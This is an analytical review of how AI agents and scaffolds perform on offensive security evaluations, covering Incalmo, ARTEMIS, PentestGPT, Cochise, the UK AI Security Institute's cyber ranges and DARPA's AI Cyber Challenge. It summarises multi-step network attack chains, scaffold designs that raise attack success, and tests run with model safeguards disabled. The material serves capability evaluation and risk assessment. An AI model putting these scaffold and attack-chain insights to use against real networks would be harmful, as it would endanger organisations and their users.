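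The budgets may not have been fully equal. Kim and colleagues say they matched the systems on reasoning tokens, but the planner design had almost the same success rate as the single agent and only about a third as many successes per 1,000 tokens. This implies it used about three times as many tokens in total, probably because of messages between agents. If so, the comparison favored the planner, which makes the results where it lost more convincing than those where it won.

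The results for independent agents probably don't carry over to hacking puzzles, where the flag shows which attempt succeeded. The planner results may be more relevant. Searching a large website for flaws can be divided up much like financial research, while an attack in which each step depends on the last is more like the Minecraft task. None of the six benchmarks is a hacking test. Terminal-Bench includes some security tasks, but with only 20 tasks per combination, its individual scores are uncertain by about 20 points either way. The trials were also short, averaging 4,800 reasoning tokens, while AISI allowed 50 million tokens of all kinds, so they hardly test long attacks in which a single agent's context fills up and a team is most likely to help.

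## Research tests on whole networks

An attack on a whole network takes much longer than the trials Kim and colleagues ran. Unlike in a single challenge, the agent has to remember what it has gained, choose among several routes, and use what it finds on one machine to get into the next. Some scaffolds greatly improve results on networks, but in the best-known experiment much of the improvement seems to have come from dependable tools and a simpler interface. Newer models can do part of the work without them.

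The 2017 breach of the credit agency Equifax was a typical attack on a whole network. The attackers broke into two web servers through a publicly known flaw and found unprotected passwords on one of them. They used the passwords to enter the database servers and copied personal data from 48 databases. A capture-the-flag challenge might test only the first step. An agent that lost track of the passwords, or never searched the right server for them, would not have reached the data.

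Two recent benchmarks measure parts of this difficulty. *RangeFactory* (2026) places each of 287 attack chains in four versions of the surrounding network. For all four models tested, the success rate was about 10 percentage points lower in the largest version than in the smallest, even though the agents knew which services and flaws to attack. One of the four, GPT-5.6-Luna, succeeded in 23.5% of its attacks. In *CyberPersistBench* (2026), GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro each installed a lasting foothold on at least one target machine in 67.7% of 65 tasks. But their results differed considerably on tasks that required several machines, so success on one machine is a poor predictor of success on a network.

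### How Incalmo works

*Incalmo* (Singer, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) presents a system for attacking networks and a benchmark, MHBench, to test it on. MHBench has 40 simulated networks of 22 to 50 machines. The researchers designed ten by hand, based on real attacks and standard layouts, and generated the other 30 with an algorithm. A system succeeds on a network if it obtains at least one critical asset, meaning a key data file or full control of a key machine, in any of five 75-minute trials. The networks have no defenders and contain only publicly known types of flaws.

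The researchers first tried existing systems on ten of the networks. The best was ExpertPromptShell, a plain agent with a shell and a prompt written with the help of a security expert at an AI company. It obtained assets on only two networks. Depending on the model and the network, 47% to 90% of its commands were irrelevant to the attack, and it carried out 6% to 41% of the relevant tasks incorrectly. It often controlled a captured machine by repeating the break-in for every command, which became less reliable with each further machine in the chain. Its context also filled with output, and one command returned more than 30,000 characters of file paths.

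Incalmo's planner is a language model that works with five high-level tasks: scan a network, move to another machine, gain higher privileges, search a machine for information, and copy data out. It never writes shell commands. It combines the tasks in short Python functions, so a single reply can order a scan of every network found so far. A hand-written program with no language model then carries out each task. The program for moving to another machine, for example, looks up the target's known weaknesses and runs a matching attack from a library.

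Three services keep track of the attack:

- a database of the machines found so far and the services running on them
- an attack graph, which works out possible routes from the current information
- a control server, which maintains connections to captured machines and passes commands to them

The planner can query the first two when it needs a fact, so most findings stay out of its prompt. In the simulation of the Equifax breach, the planner took over one web server that gave it no further access. It then took over the other and found the passwords, which it used to enter the databases and copy their contents.

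Incalmo runs only one language model, so it could also be described as a single agent with unusually high-level tools. Its score, high or low, is therefore weak evidence of how well teams of models perform.

### Incalmo's results

The main comparison used Claude Sonnet 4 in both systems.

| Result on MHBench | Incalmo (of 40 networks) | Plain agent (of 40 networks) |
|---|---|---|
| At least one asset in five trials | 37 | 3 |
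| At least one asset in every trial | 28 | 0 |
| At least half of the assets over five trials | 21 | 0 |
| All of the assets over five trials | 9 | 0 |

Successful attacks took between 12 and 54 minutes and cost at most $15 in model fees. Incalmo obtained more assets than the plain agent on all 37 networks where it succeeded. Chance can't explain a gap this large, though it could explain many of the differences between scaffolds on single challenges.

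The result is less certain to hold on other networks, because the same researchers built the system and the benchmark. Anthropic, which collaborated on the work, cautioned that some of Incalmo's tools were made with these test scenarios in mind and that real networks would require new ones. The 40 networks are also less varied than one might expect, because an algorithm generated most of them.

On the three networks where Incalmo failed, the agent needed to scan from outside and again from a captured machine inside. The planner didn't seem to account for the possibility that the two scans could give different results. In other trials it stopped after obtaining one asset, although it could have found more routes in the attack graph.

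### Where Incalmo's gain came from

The choice of planner made less difference than the scaffold. Singer and colleagues ran Incalmo with ten models on the ten networks from their first test, and each model succeeded on six to nine of them. Together, the smaller models obtained assets on nine networks with Incalmo, while the larger models obtained assets on only two as plain agents. With Incalmo, Claude Haiku 3.5 copied every database in the Equifax simulation, while Sonnet 4 as a plain agent copied one file. However, smaller models could waste time. In one trial, Haiku lost 35 minutes by infecting 15 web servers twice.

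The researchers then removed the planner's access to the database and attack graph, and Incalmo succeeded on one to five fewer networks, depending on the model. When they instead replaced the five high-level tasks with 19 low-level actions, such as reading a file or exploiting one particular flaw, none of the ten models succeeded on any network. Those actions mirrored the ones the task programs use, so the planner still had the necessary attacks but couldn't combine them successfully. This suggests that the level at which a model gives orders can matter as much as which attacks are available. However, this test also prevented the models from writing their own commands, so it doesn't represent an ordinary agent with a shell.

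In the last experiment, Singer and colleagues replaced the hand-written programs with sub-agents running on Claude Sonnet 3.5, which was also the planner. With all five programs replaced, the system failed on all three networks tested. When they replaced only the program for moving between machines, the system succeeded on all three. The division of labour was the same in both cases, so success also depended on how dependable the sub-agents were.

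Dependability matters so much on a network because an attack can take many steps, and each one adds a chance of failure. If an attack requires 20 steps in a row and each works 95% of the time, the whole attack succeeds 36% of the time. If each step works 99% of the time, the attack succeeds 82% of the time. Real agents can retry failed steps, so the effect is smaller in practice, but an undetected error early in an attack can still prevent them from finding any of the machines beyond that point.

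The experiment covered only three networks and allowed each sub-agent at most ten interactions per task, so it doesn't show that model-driven sub-agents are useless in general. Singer and colleagues saw similar results with Sonnet 4, but did not report tests with a more recent model. The hand-written programs weren't sufficient by themselves. Caldera, a conventional attack tool with more than 1,000 actions and no language model, failed on the ten networks from the first test. Incalmo seems to have needed a model to choose the steps and conventional software to carry them out.

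*Autonomous Adversary* (2026) criticises this approach for working around models' difficulty with raw commands, and tests agents that must issue their own commands on a protected Windows network. The objection is fair when measuring a model's own skill. But an attacker can also use a toolkit, so an assessment of what a model enables should probably include both kinds of test.

### Newer models on MHBench networks

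Two groups have since run newer models on MHBench networks without Incalmo. In Anthropic's *AI models are showing a greater ability to find and exploit vulnerabilities* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on a minority of the nine networks tested, using only a shell on a Kali Linux machine. It copied all the personal data in the Equifax simulation in two of five trials, while Sonnet 3.5 had failed every time without Incalmo. Sonnet 4.5 recognised the flaw at once and wrote a working attack from memory, the kind of skill Incalmo's programs had supplied. It made no progress on five of the nine networks without Incalmo.

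Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, tested Claude Opus 4.6 on eight networks, using Alias Robotics' scaffold CAI. The model captured 67 of 164 flags in 60-minute sessions. It captured every flag on the four smaller networks, 20 of 30 on one large network and 8 of 25 on another. These figures imply that it captured none of the 70 flags on the remaining two.

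This would count as success on six of eight networks by Singer and colleagues' criterion of obtaining at least one asset. An earlier version of CAI with Sonnet 4 had obtained nothing on any of their ten networks. The better model is probably the main reason for the improvement, but some of these networks were much smaller than the originals. The Equifax version, for example, had only six machines. On the large network where Opus 4.6 captured 20 flags, it missed the last ten because it never found the service that led to the databases. Incalmo's three failures also came from overlooking a route inside the network.

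Neither group reports how the newer model performs with Incalmo on the same networks, so it is unclear how much of the original gap remains.

### The Game of Active Directory

GOAD, short for "Game of Active Directory", is the five-machine Windows network used in the PentestGPT v2 tests. Active Directory is Microsoft's system for managing an organisation's accounts and machines, which it groups into domains. GOAD has three domains, and an attacker usually has to collect passwords or other credentials in one place and use them in another. Peng and colleagues consider GOAD closer to a real company's Active Directory system than any other existing test network.

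PentestGPT v2 compromised four of the five machines, while earlier systems compromised at most two. With GPT-5.2, it compromised the same four in all three trials, typically for $28.50 and in about three hours. Deng and colleagues report that it found a route to the fifth machine, the main domain controller, but ran out of tokens before completing the attack. The plain agent in their ablation compromised two machines, as many as either of the older teams they tested on the same model. Those teams therefore had no visible advantage, although a test with five machines can detect only large differences.

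A much smaller program may have done better. In *Cochise*, Happe and Cito (2026) describe a scaffold with a core of 630 lines of code. A planner keeps a tree of tasks and assigns them one at a time, each to a new executor that starts with an empty context, runs commands and returns a summary. They ran it five times with each of two models, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. Every run compromised at least one domain, and three of the five runs with each model compromised all three domains. Opus captured 38 accounts per hour, compared with 16 for Gemini, but cost $21.35 per hour, compared with $1.75.

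The results for PentestGPT v2 and Cochise are not directly comparable. Deng and colleagues counted machines, while Happe and Cito counted domains. An attacker who controls a domain normally controls the machines in it, so Cochise's best runs probably went further than PentestGPT v2 did. But the main results come from different models, and the budgets may have differed. Cochise starts with control of a Linux machine inside the network.

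Two results with nearly the same model suggest that these details matter a lot. Deng and colleagues tested an earlier version of Cochise with Gemini 3 Flash, and it compromised only two of the five machines. Happe and Cito used a preview version of the same model and took over all three domains in most runs. The improvement therefore probably comes from changes to the scaffold, the instructions, the budget or the way of counting success rather than from a better model, but the papers don't provide enough information to tell which.

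Cochise is small but still has a planner and sub-agents, so it doesn't show that structure is unnecessary. In pilot runs, Happe and Cito also tried mini-SWE-agent, which has neither. It made some initial break-ins but did not progress to a longer attack. They caution that this was one scaffold with one model at one time, and they expect a given task to need less scaffolding as models improve. They also think GOAD has little room left to measure progress. GOAD resembles a badly maintained network at a small company and, unlike MHBench, does not separate its machines into protected zones.

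### ARTEMIS on a university network

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2026) used a university's live computer science network, with about 8,000 machines in 12 subnetworks, rather than a simulated network with planted flaws. Ten professionals and several AI systems searched the university's network for flaws, and the study counted up to ten hours of active work for each.

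ARTEMIS, the researchers' own scaffold, has a supervisor that can start any number of sub-agents and a separate module that writes instructions for each one. The sub-agents run on a modified version of Codex. A triage module tries to reproduce every finding before ARTEMIS submits it. When the supervisor judges the work finished, the system summarises the work so far, clears the context and starts a new session, so it can run for many hours.

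Lin and colleagues ran two versions of ARTEMIS. One used GPT-5 throughout, while the other used Claude Sonnet 4 for the sub-agents and rotated the supervisor among five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Six other AI set-ups took part, but three of them found nothing. The table includes the five AI systems that submitted findings. The score rewards findings that are severe or technically difficult.

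| System | Model | Findings submitted | Valid findings | Score | Rank of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARTEMIS | Mixed | 11 | 9 | 95.2 | 2 |
| ARTEMIS | GPT-5 | 11 | 6 | 53.2 | 7 |
| Codex | GPT-5 | 7 | 4 | 38.6 | 11 |
| Cy-Agent | Claude Sonnet 4 | 7 | 4 | 23.6 | 14 |
| Cy-Agent | GPT-5 | 5 | 4 | 19.4 | 15 |

The mixed version of ARTEMIS outscored nine of the ten professionals. It would have come third by number of valid findings, behind two people with 13 each, but it was less accurate than the professionals. Two of its 11 submissions were invalid. Of the GPT-5 version's 11 submissions, four were invalid and one was a duplicate. The ten professionals submitted 71 findings, of which two were invalid or duplicates. ARTEMIS once reported a successful login when the site had sent it back to the login page.

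The mixed version came second and cost $59 an hour, about the same as the $60 that Lin and colleagues give for a professional. The GPT-5 version came seventh and cost $18 an hour, a figure that accounts of the study often wrongly attach to the second-place result. Neither version's cost includes the person who watched the agents throughout and could stop them.

With GPT-5, ARTEMIS scored 38% higher than Codex and nearly three times as high as Cy-Agent. The comparison with Codex is particularly useful because ARTEMIS's sub-agents are based on it. Most of the difference came from harder findings. But Codex stopped after less than 20 minutes and Cy-Agent after less than two hours, while ARTEMIS worked for the full ten hours. The scaffold helps ARTEMIS keep working, but the test can't show whether supervision and specialised instructions helped beyond the extra working time. Restarting Codex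 until it had used the same budget would have made the comparison fairer.

The mixed version's lead over the GPT-5 version is also hard to interpret. Lin and colleagues attribute it to Sonnet 4's stronger security knowledge. In Cy-Agent, however, the two models scored within about four points of each other, while the two versions of ARTEMIS were 42 points apart. The varied supervisors may have contributed, or the gap may partly be luck, since each set-up ran only once.

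Incalmo, which had succeeded on 37 of 40 simulated networks, found nothing in this test. Lin and colleagues say its rigid structure made it stall during early reconnaissance. This fits Anthropic's warning that its tools would need additions for real networks. Claude Code and MAPTA, another multi-agent system, also found nothing, solely because their models refused the task. The same models did not refuse when used within ARTEMIS, so these two results aren't evidence of low capability.

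ARTEMIS's main difficulty was noticing flaws. Lin and colleagues gave it hints about four flaws that it had missed and people had found, and it found each one with at least one level of hint. It tended to submit a minor problem and move on, whereas the best professionals used a first finding to go deeper. It also struggled with graphical interfaces, and so missed a serious flaw that eight of the ten professionals found. However, it could investigate several leads at once, with up to eight sub-agents running in parallel, while one professional noted a vulnerable server and never went back to it.

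### Whether stronger models remove the advantage

The ARTEMIS results are some of the best evidence that tests on whole networks show benefits of structure that don't appear in tests on single puzzles. On Cybench, GPT-5 solved 48.6% of the challenges in ARTEMIS and 45.9% in Cy-Agent, a difference that Lin and colleagues attribute to chance. On the university network, the same two set-ups scored 53.2 and 19.4. A single puzzle requires little record-keeping and offers few leads to follow in parallel, so a scaffold that helps with both adds little.

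The strongest evidence on the other side comes from Dante, a commercial training network with 15 machines and 27 flags. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues tested Opus 4.6 on it as a single agent, as a group of agents working separately, and as a team that exchanged messages. In the two group designs, the main agent chose how many others to start. The best run of each design captured 14 verified flags in about eight hours. The team that exchanged messages had reported 19, but it obtained five of them after looking up published solutions. Opus 4.5 captured eight at most, so the best score changed with the model but didn't improve when agents were added. These are the best results from a small number of runs, and technical faults cut short eight of the ten single-agent runs with Opus 4.5.

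The Dante and GOAD experiments seem to disagree because they tested different kinds of structure. On Dante, the researchers added agents. PentestGPT v2, which its developers count as a single agent, compromised twice as many machines on GOAD when it had planning and an external record of its findings and possible routes. Incalmo's database and attack graph do a similar job and also improved results. The evidence for keeping such records is therefore better than the evidence for adding agents, at least on networks of this size. Parallel agents have much more to do on a network of 8,000 machines, but nobody has compared ARTEMIS with an equally persistent single agent on one that large.

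Stronger models have clearly reduced the need for hand-written attack programs. Sonnet 4.5 could write an attack that Sonnet 3.5 had needed Incalmo to carry out, and AISI has since observed Claude Mythos Preview carrying out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks (see "The UK AI Security Institute's network simulations"). It is less clear that they remove the need for help with search and memory. GPT-5.2 still benefited from both kinds of help on GOAD, and Opus 4.6 overlooked a route on a network of 30 machines.

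None of the attacks described so far faced a normal active defence, which could change the value of a scaffold again. Even at the university, the IT staff knew about the test and allowed actions they would otherwise have blocked. When Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues gave a defending agent full access to every machine on two MHBench networks, Opus 4.6 captured no flags on either. The defender stopped it largely by blocking network traffic, which made the servers unreachable and would presumably have shut out ordinary users too. A less drastic defence might still detect an agent that, like ExpertPromptShell, sends many irrelevant commands, so a scaffold that wastes fewer actions could matter more on a defended network.

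## The UK AI Security Institute's network simulations

The Incalmo, ARTEMIS and PentestGPT v2 projects studied what a better scaffold could do. AISI has mostly kept the scaffold simple and run each new model on the same cyber ranges. GPT-4o, the oldest model in the series, completed an average of fewer than two steps of a 32-step attack. By May 2026, a version of Claude Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in more than half of its attempts. A model can therefore complete a long attack without a planner or specialists, although these tests can't show whether a team would have done better.

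### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

SpecterOps, a security company, designed and built AISI's first two ranges, The Last Ones and Cooling Tower. Its sales page, *Cyber Ranges for AI*, quotes AISI thanking the company for the work.

The Last Ones has 32 steps, from reconnaissance to control of a whole corporate network with several segments. Cooling Tower has seven steps and simulates an industrial control system, the computers that run physical equipment. An attacker in Cooling Tower has to get through ordinary office systems as well as the industrial ones.

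AISI averages the number of completed steps over all of a model's runs at a given token budget. It also groups the steps of The Last Ones into milestones. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, the ninth and last milestone is full network takeover.

The step count can make a model look closer to finishing than it is, because later steps tend to be harder. AISI's paper *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. The best run completed 22 of the 32 steps, or 69%. But the paper equates those 22 steps with about six of the 14 hours that a human expert would need, or 43%. On these estimates, an expert would spend about 16 minutes on each step the model completed and 48 minutes on each of the ten it didn't. (AISI has since put the total at 20 hours instead of 14.)

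The agent is a single model in the plain loop that McFadyen and colleagues describe, with no planner or assigned specialists. Runs of 100 million tokens presumably also need a tool to condense the history, as AISI's longest runs on single challenges did.

### Three months of rapid progress

With 10 million tokens, the average number of steps completed on The Last Ones rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out 18 months later. Raising the budget to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59% in relative terms. A 59% gain would take Opus 4.6 from 9.8 steps to about 16, the average AISI later published for that model.

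Better models therefore added about eight steps over 18 months, and using ten times as many tokens added about six for the newest of them. An attacker can buy more tokens without any technical skill. But extra tokens did little for the older models. The Decoder describes GPT-4o's curve as flattening early, while the curves for the newest models rise steeply after the first million tokens.

In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported the first complete solution of The Last Ones. Mythos Preview finished the attack in three of its ten attempts and completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model. Both models could use up to 100 million tokens per run.

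Mythos completed roughly 220 steps in total, 96 of them in the three runs it finished. Its other seven runs must have averaged about 18 steps, not many more than Opus 4.6 managed. Much of the difference between the two models therefore came from the few runs in which Mythos got past the hard final steps. If Opus 4.6 kept gaining six steps with every tenfold increase in tokens, it would need about a billion tokens to match Mythos's average. It would probably need more, since the later steps take longer.

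Mythos could not complete the Cooling Tower range in April. The most recent models in AISI's earlier paper were the first to complete any of the range's seven steps reliably, but they averaged only 1.2 to 1.4 steps and never completed more than three. AISI explains that Mythos got stuck in the ordinary computing parts of the range, so its failure is weak evidence about its skill at attacking industrial systems.

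AISI tested a later version of Mythos Preview the following month, and *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) quotes the results. The later version completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. The improvement on The Last Ones could be chance, because if the two versions were equally good, the later one would still lead by at least this much about 18% of the time. The Cooling Tower result is more informative because no model had completed that range before.

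Reports differ on how often OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones. gentic.news, an AI news site, gives two complete solutions in ten attempts, and *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* gives three. Both figures are probably right, because the lower one comes from the GPT-5.5 evaluation that AISI published on 30 April and the higher one from its post in mid-May. AISI may also have tested a different version of the model for the May post, since The Decoder reports that the chart labels it "GPT-5.5-Cyber". By either figure, GPT-5.5 was about as successful as the first version of Mythos.

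### The same models on single challenges

AISI also tests models on capture-the-flag challenges, which it sorts by difficulty. No model could solve any expert-level challenge before April 2025. The table compares scores on these challenges with results on the ranges.

| Model | Expert challenges | The Last Ones completed | Cooling Tower completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 52.4% | 0 of 10 | No |
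| GPT-5.5 | 71.4% | 2 of 10, later 3 of 10 | No |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April | 68.6% or 73% | 3 of 10 | No |
| Claude Mythos Preview, May | – | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

Mythos has two scores, but the difference is too small to matter here. AISI gave 73% in its April post, while gentic.news and Digital Today both report 68.6% from the later evaluation of GPT-5.5. The percentages with a decimal are all consistent with 21 challenges attempted five times each. That would mean GPT-5.5 succeeded in 75 of 105 attempts and Mythos in 72, which is practically the same. Epoch AI, a research organisation that reviewed the public evidence on Mythos, notes that sceptics have cited Mythos's similarity to GPT-5.5 on cyber benchmarks to argue that fears about Mythos were exaggerated.

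GPT-5.4 did worse than the other two models on both the challenges and the ranges, but the ranges reveal weaknesses that the challenges don't. GPT-5.4 succeeded in about half of its attempts at expert challenges and never finished The Last Ones. GPT-5.5 took under 11 minutes to solve a challenge that required it to work out how a finished program functioned. AISI estimated that a human expert might need 12 hours for that challenge, according to Digital Today. But GPT-5.5 usually failed to complete a network attack that would take an expert 14 to 20 hours, so the time a human needs for a task is an incomplete measure of how difficult it is for a model.

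Irregular found a similar pattern with newer models. GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of Irregular's 22 single challenges at least once, which leaves little room for a stronger model to score higher. On CyScenarioBench, which tests complete attacks, including planning and recovery from failures, Irregular reports an average success rate of 59% for GPT-6 Astra and 27% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

Single agents' scores on AISI's ranges in early 2026 were likewise low enough for a team to improve on, though they don't show that a team would have done better.

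### Zero Energy

The Last Ones had become too easy a test for the best models. It had no active defenders and little defensive software, setting off an alarm carried no penalty, and its builders had deliberately left a route through it. AISI therefore spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with SpecterOps. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its security design.

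Zero Energy simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The network's builders did not plant a route for an attacker. According to AISI's paper *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the aim was to test whether a model could find and exploit its own route through a network whose designers had considered the likely threats.

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes a simulated company with three separate Active Directory systems, for its corporate, management and research machines. Administrators use a dedicated workstation for their most sensitive work, the network signs or encrypts its internal traffic, and security software runs on the machines. The model starts on a Kali Linux machine with access to the network but no account on any of the company's systems. Its one objective is to recover the scrambled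 form of the password for the research domain's main administrator account, which would let it take control of the Windows machines in that domain.

AISI published the results on 1 December 2026 for three OpenAI models.

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
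| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An unrelated technical fault cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. The five-hour time and $50 cost in many headlines come from GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took about a third of the median time. Twelve successes in 12 runs don't establish that the model always succeeds, since a model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed in all 12 about one time in 20.

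The median run with GPT-6.2 Astra used 73.1 million tokens, less than the 100 million that AISI had allowed on The Last Ones. The improvement since April therefore doesn't appear to have come from a much larger budget. GPT-6.2 Astra was also nearly three times as fast as GPT-6 Astra, which isn't reflected in the success rates.

AISI was particularly struck that the two Astra models got in by forming hypotheses about the hardened services, designing experiments to test them, and combining what they learned on different systems. The models also built tools they lacked and repaired ones that didn't work. AISI had not observed this behaviour on its earlier ranges. It seems to reflect a broader skill at finding new flaws, since the models also differed sharply on Irregular's easiest tests on real software, where GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63% and GPT-5.6 Sol on 14%.

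### How much easier the range was than intended

An error in the network's configuration gave the models more access than AISI had planned. They could reach protected internal services directly from their starting machine, without breaking into the outward-facing systems. They still had no passwords, but the test effectively began after an attacker had gained a foothold, so the result is not evidence that the models could have broken in from outside. The Last Ones, the older range, also starts from a foothold, so the error doesn't make Zero Energy easier than it in this respect. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

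All the models apparently had this advantage, but GPT-5.6 Sol still failed every time, so the error can't fully explain why the other two succeeded.

Automated software protected Zero Energy's individual machines, but no person or AI system investigated alerts or responded to the attack. A model that takes 15 hours and runs many experiments might well attract attention on a monitored network, but the test can't show whether it would. AISI had also turned off a group of Windows protections, including one for stored login secrets, because they didn't work well inside the simulation. The machines lacked security updates released since September.

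The network was also unusual in being small and having no cloud services, real users or old forgotten systems. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that this gave the models less to search but also fewer ways in, so a real company's network could be easier or harder to break into.

AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards disabled. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) states that the results don't reflect performance with safeguards in place, as in public use. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI ran GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November, before its release. Disabling safeguards is the right choice for measuring capability, because a test doesn't show what a model could do if the model refuses, as Claude Code did in the ARTEMIS study. Estimating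 the risk from the public product also requires evidence on how well the safeguards hold.

### What a simple scaffold can show about teams

AISI's results on The Last Ones and Cooling Tower show that a model doesn't need a planner, specialists or hand-written attack programs to complete a long attack on a weakly defended network. Keeping the scaffold the same also makes models easier to compare. If one model averages 10 steps and the next averages 22, a new division of labour can't explain the difference. A model may still happen to suit a scaffold's rules, as the experiments with CTFSOLVER and XBow-Competition showed, but that is unlikely to explain a rise from two steps to a complete attack.

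Zero Energy is good evidence of what the two Astra models can do, but it is less clear evidence about single agents. Thesis9 does not specify the scaffold or whether the models could start sub-agents. It reports that the models had no human help, but current coding agents can divide their own work, so each model could still have worked with other copies of itself.

Results from a simple scaffold are also a bad guide to what a weaker model could do with better support. In September 2026, the consulting firm Booz Allen published a ranking of 18 models tested with even less support than AISI provides. Constantin (2026), in *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking*, reports that each model had its own attacking machine and issued one command at a time, with no tool menu or supporting software. The score combined success at finding flaws in finished programs with progress through a defended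 corporate network. Booz Allen checked that progress against the network's records instead of relying on the models' claims.

Claude Mythos came first with a score of 80 and was the only model to take over the network without first being given a stolen password. Booz Allen then gave the 15th-place model an attack scaffold, and that model matched Claude Mythos. The firm concluded that the ranking was the wrong lesson to draw from its study. The result covers only one model, and an attack scaffold can contain much of the expertise that the model lacks, as Incalmo's did. Still, anyone who had used the ranking to decide which models were safe to release would have seriously misjudged at least one.

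GPT-5.6 Sol's failure on Zero Energy calls for the same caution, because AISI acknowledges that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. AISI also describes what it measured as "a floor, not a ceiling" and says that better scaffolding or a person directing the agent could improve results on the range.

AISI would have to compare a team with a single agent on the same range, with the same model, tools and token budget, to learn whether the team adds anything. GPT-5.6 Sol would suit this test better than GPT-6.2 Astra. Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, so a team could not improve its success rate, although parallel agents might shorten the 15 hours. If a team running on Sol solved Zero Energy and an equally persistent single agent did not, that would be strong evidence that team structure still matters on a hard network. It would also mean that tests with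 the simple scaffold had understated how dangerous an older, already released model was.

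## DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

The US defence research agency DARPA ran the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) from 2023 to 2025. It gave every finalist the same tasks and budget but, unlike AISI's tests with a simple scaffold, let each build whatever system it liked around commercial language models. The finalists all combined models with fuzzers and other conventional tools, and together they found many flaws that fuzzing alone missed. The final ranking is a poor guide to which design was best because several systems broke down partway through.

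### The task

The teams built cyber reasoning systems, programs that find and repair software flaws without human help. A similar DARPA contest, held from 2014 to 2016 before language models were available, used compiled programs made for the event. In AIxCC, the systems worked on the source code of real open-source software.

Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) give the fullest account of the final in *SoK*. Some of them competed, including members of the winning team, and others helped organise the event. These roles gave them access to every finalist's code and the official records, but also gave some of them a stake in how the results look.

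The organisers drew on 24 projects of between 16,000 and 4.9 million lines of code and inserted 63 flaws, 40 in C and 23 in Java. Most were new variations on old flaws, so that models could not simply recall them. Seven finalists' systems worked on the code for about 143 hours, and each could spend up to $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on models. Teams could not intervene once their systems were running, so, as *PatchIsland* (2026) points out, a single failure could stop a system permanently.

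The competition had two main kinds of task. In a full scan, the system had 12 hours to find flaws anywhere in the code. In a delta scan, the system also received a recent change to the code and had six hours to find any flaws the change had introduced. Up to eight tasks could run at once, according to *ATLANTIS*, the winning team's technical report (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2025).

To prove a flaw, a system had to produce an input that made the program crash or otherwise misbehave. Each scored task came with fuzzing harnesses, small programs that pass an input to one part of the software (unrelated to the "harness" around a model). A crash is well short of a working attack, and the systems didn't have to break into a network or avoid a defender. The competition therefore tested an early part of an attacker's work, as well as the ability to repair flaws, which an attacker doesn't need.

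### What the scoring rewarded

A proof earned one or two points, depending on how quickly it arrived, and a correct patch earned three to six. The systems also received 13 reports from static analysers, which examine code without running it, and earned up to one point for correctly judging whether a report described a real flaw. A system could bundle a proof with the matching patch or report. A correct bundle earned up to seven points, and a wrong one could lose as many.

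The score for each task was

accuracy multiplier × (proofs + patches + report verdicts + bundles).

The multiplier penalized wrong submissions fairly lightly. A system lost 6% of its points on a task if half of its submissions were wrong, and 13% if 60% were.

These weights favoured repair over discovery. The winner, Team Atlanta, earned only 80 of its 393 points from proofs. Another finalist, 42-b3yond-6ug, proved 41 flaws, almost as many as Team Atlanta's 43, but finished sixth because it lost most of its patch points to a bug in its submission software. The number of flaws proved is more informative than the final score for assessing capability.

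### How a cyber reasoning system works

The system first builds the program with crash detectors switched on and runs many fuzzers in parallel. A fuzzer makes random changes to existing inputs and keeps those that reach new code. It is fast but has little information about which inputs the program accepts, so it can get stuck at a check. If the program continues only when four particular bytes have the right values, a random guess has a 1 in 2^32 (about 4.3 billion) chance of being right. Fuzzers have ways around simple checks like this, but they have more trouble when the program first decompresses or decodes its input.

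A model can read a program's code and work out what a check in it requires. Six of the seven finalists used models to create starting inputs for their fuzzers, usually by having a model write a short Python program that generated them. Five also had agents that tried to prove flaws directly. In most of these systems, static analysis or a model first listed suspicious places in the code. An agent then wrote an input for each, ran the program and used the result to revise the input. Three teams split this job between two agents, one that got the program to run the suspicious code and one that made it fail there.

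The two methods can help each other. An agent's failed input may be close enough that a fuzzer can trigger the flaw by making random changes to it. A fuzzer may also reach the suspicious code without triggering the flaw, which gives the agent a starting point. In both cases, running the program shows whether a proof works.

To write a patch, a model receives the crash report, searches the code for the cause and proposes a change. The system rebuilds the program, replays the crashing input and usually runs the project's own tests. If one of these steps fails, the model receives the error and tries again.

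### Three finalists compared

Team Atlanta's system, Atlantis, ran several independent approaches in parallel: three bug-finding systems (one for C, one for Java and one for both) and eight patching agents. Team Atlanta deliberately made the bug finders different. The C system heavily altered the program when compiling it, which was risky, while Atlantis-Multilang, the system for both languages, did not change the build. A conventional program, rather than a language model, divided the budget, checked each proof of a bug and passed it to the patching agents. Atlantis was therefore hierarchical, but no language model acted as overall planner.

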